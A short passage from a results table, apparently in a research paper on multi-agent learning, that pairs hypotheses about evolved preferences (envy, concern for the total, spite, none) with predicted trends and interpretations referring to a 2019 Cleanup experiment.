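| Envy only | Stays the same | Falls | Holding out for more or deterring greedy neighbours pays. It would not explain why agents that are ahead should share. |
| Concern for the total | Rises | Rises | Cooperation can evolve without a preference for equality, as the weights from the 2019 Cleanup experiment suggest. |
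| Spite | Falls | Falls | Selection rewards agents for harming rivals. If so, spite should become rarer in larger populations. |
| Nothing | As under drift | As under drift | Selection is too weak, the search fails to find a useful preference, or selfishness wins. Starting half the population with inequity aversion would help to show which. |
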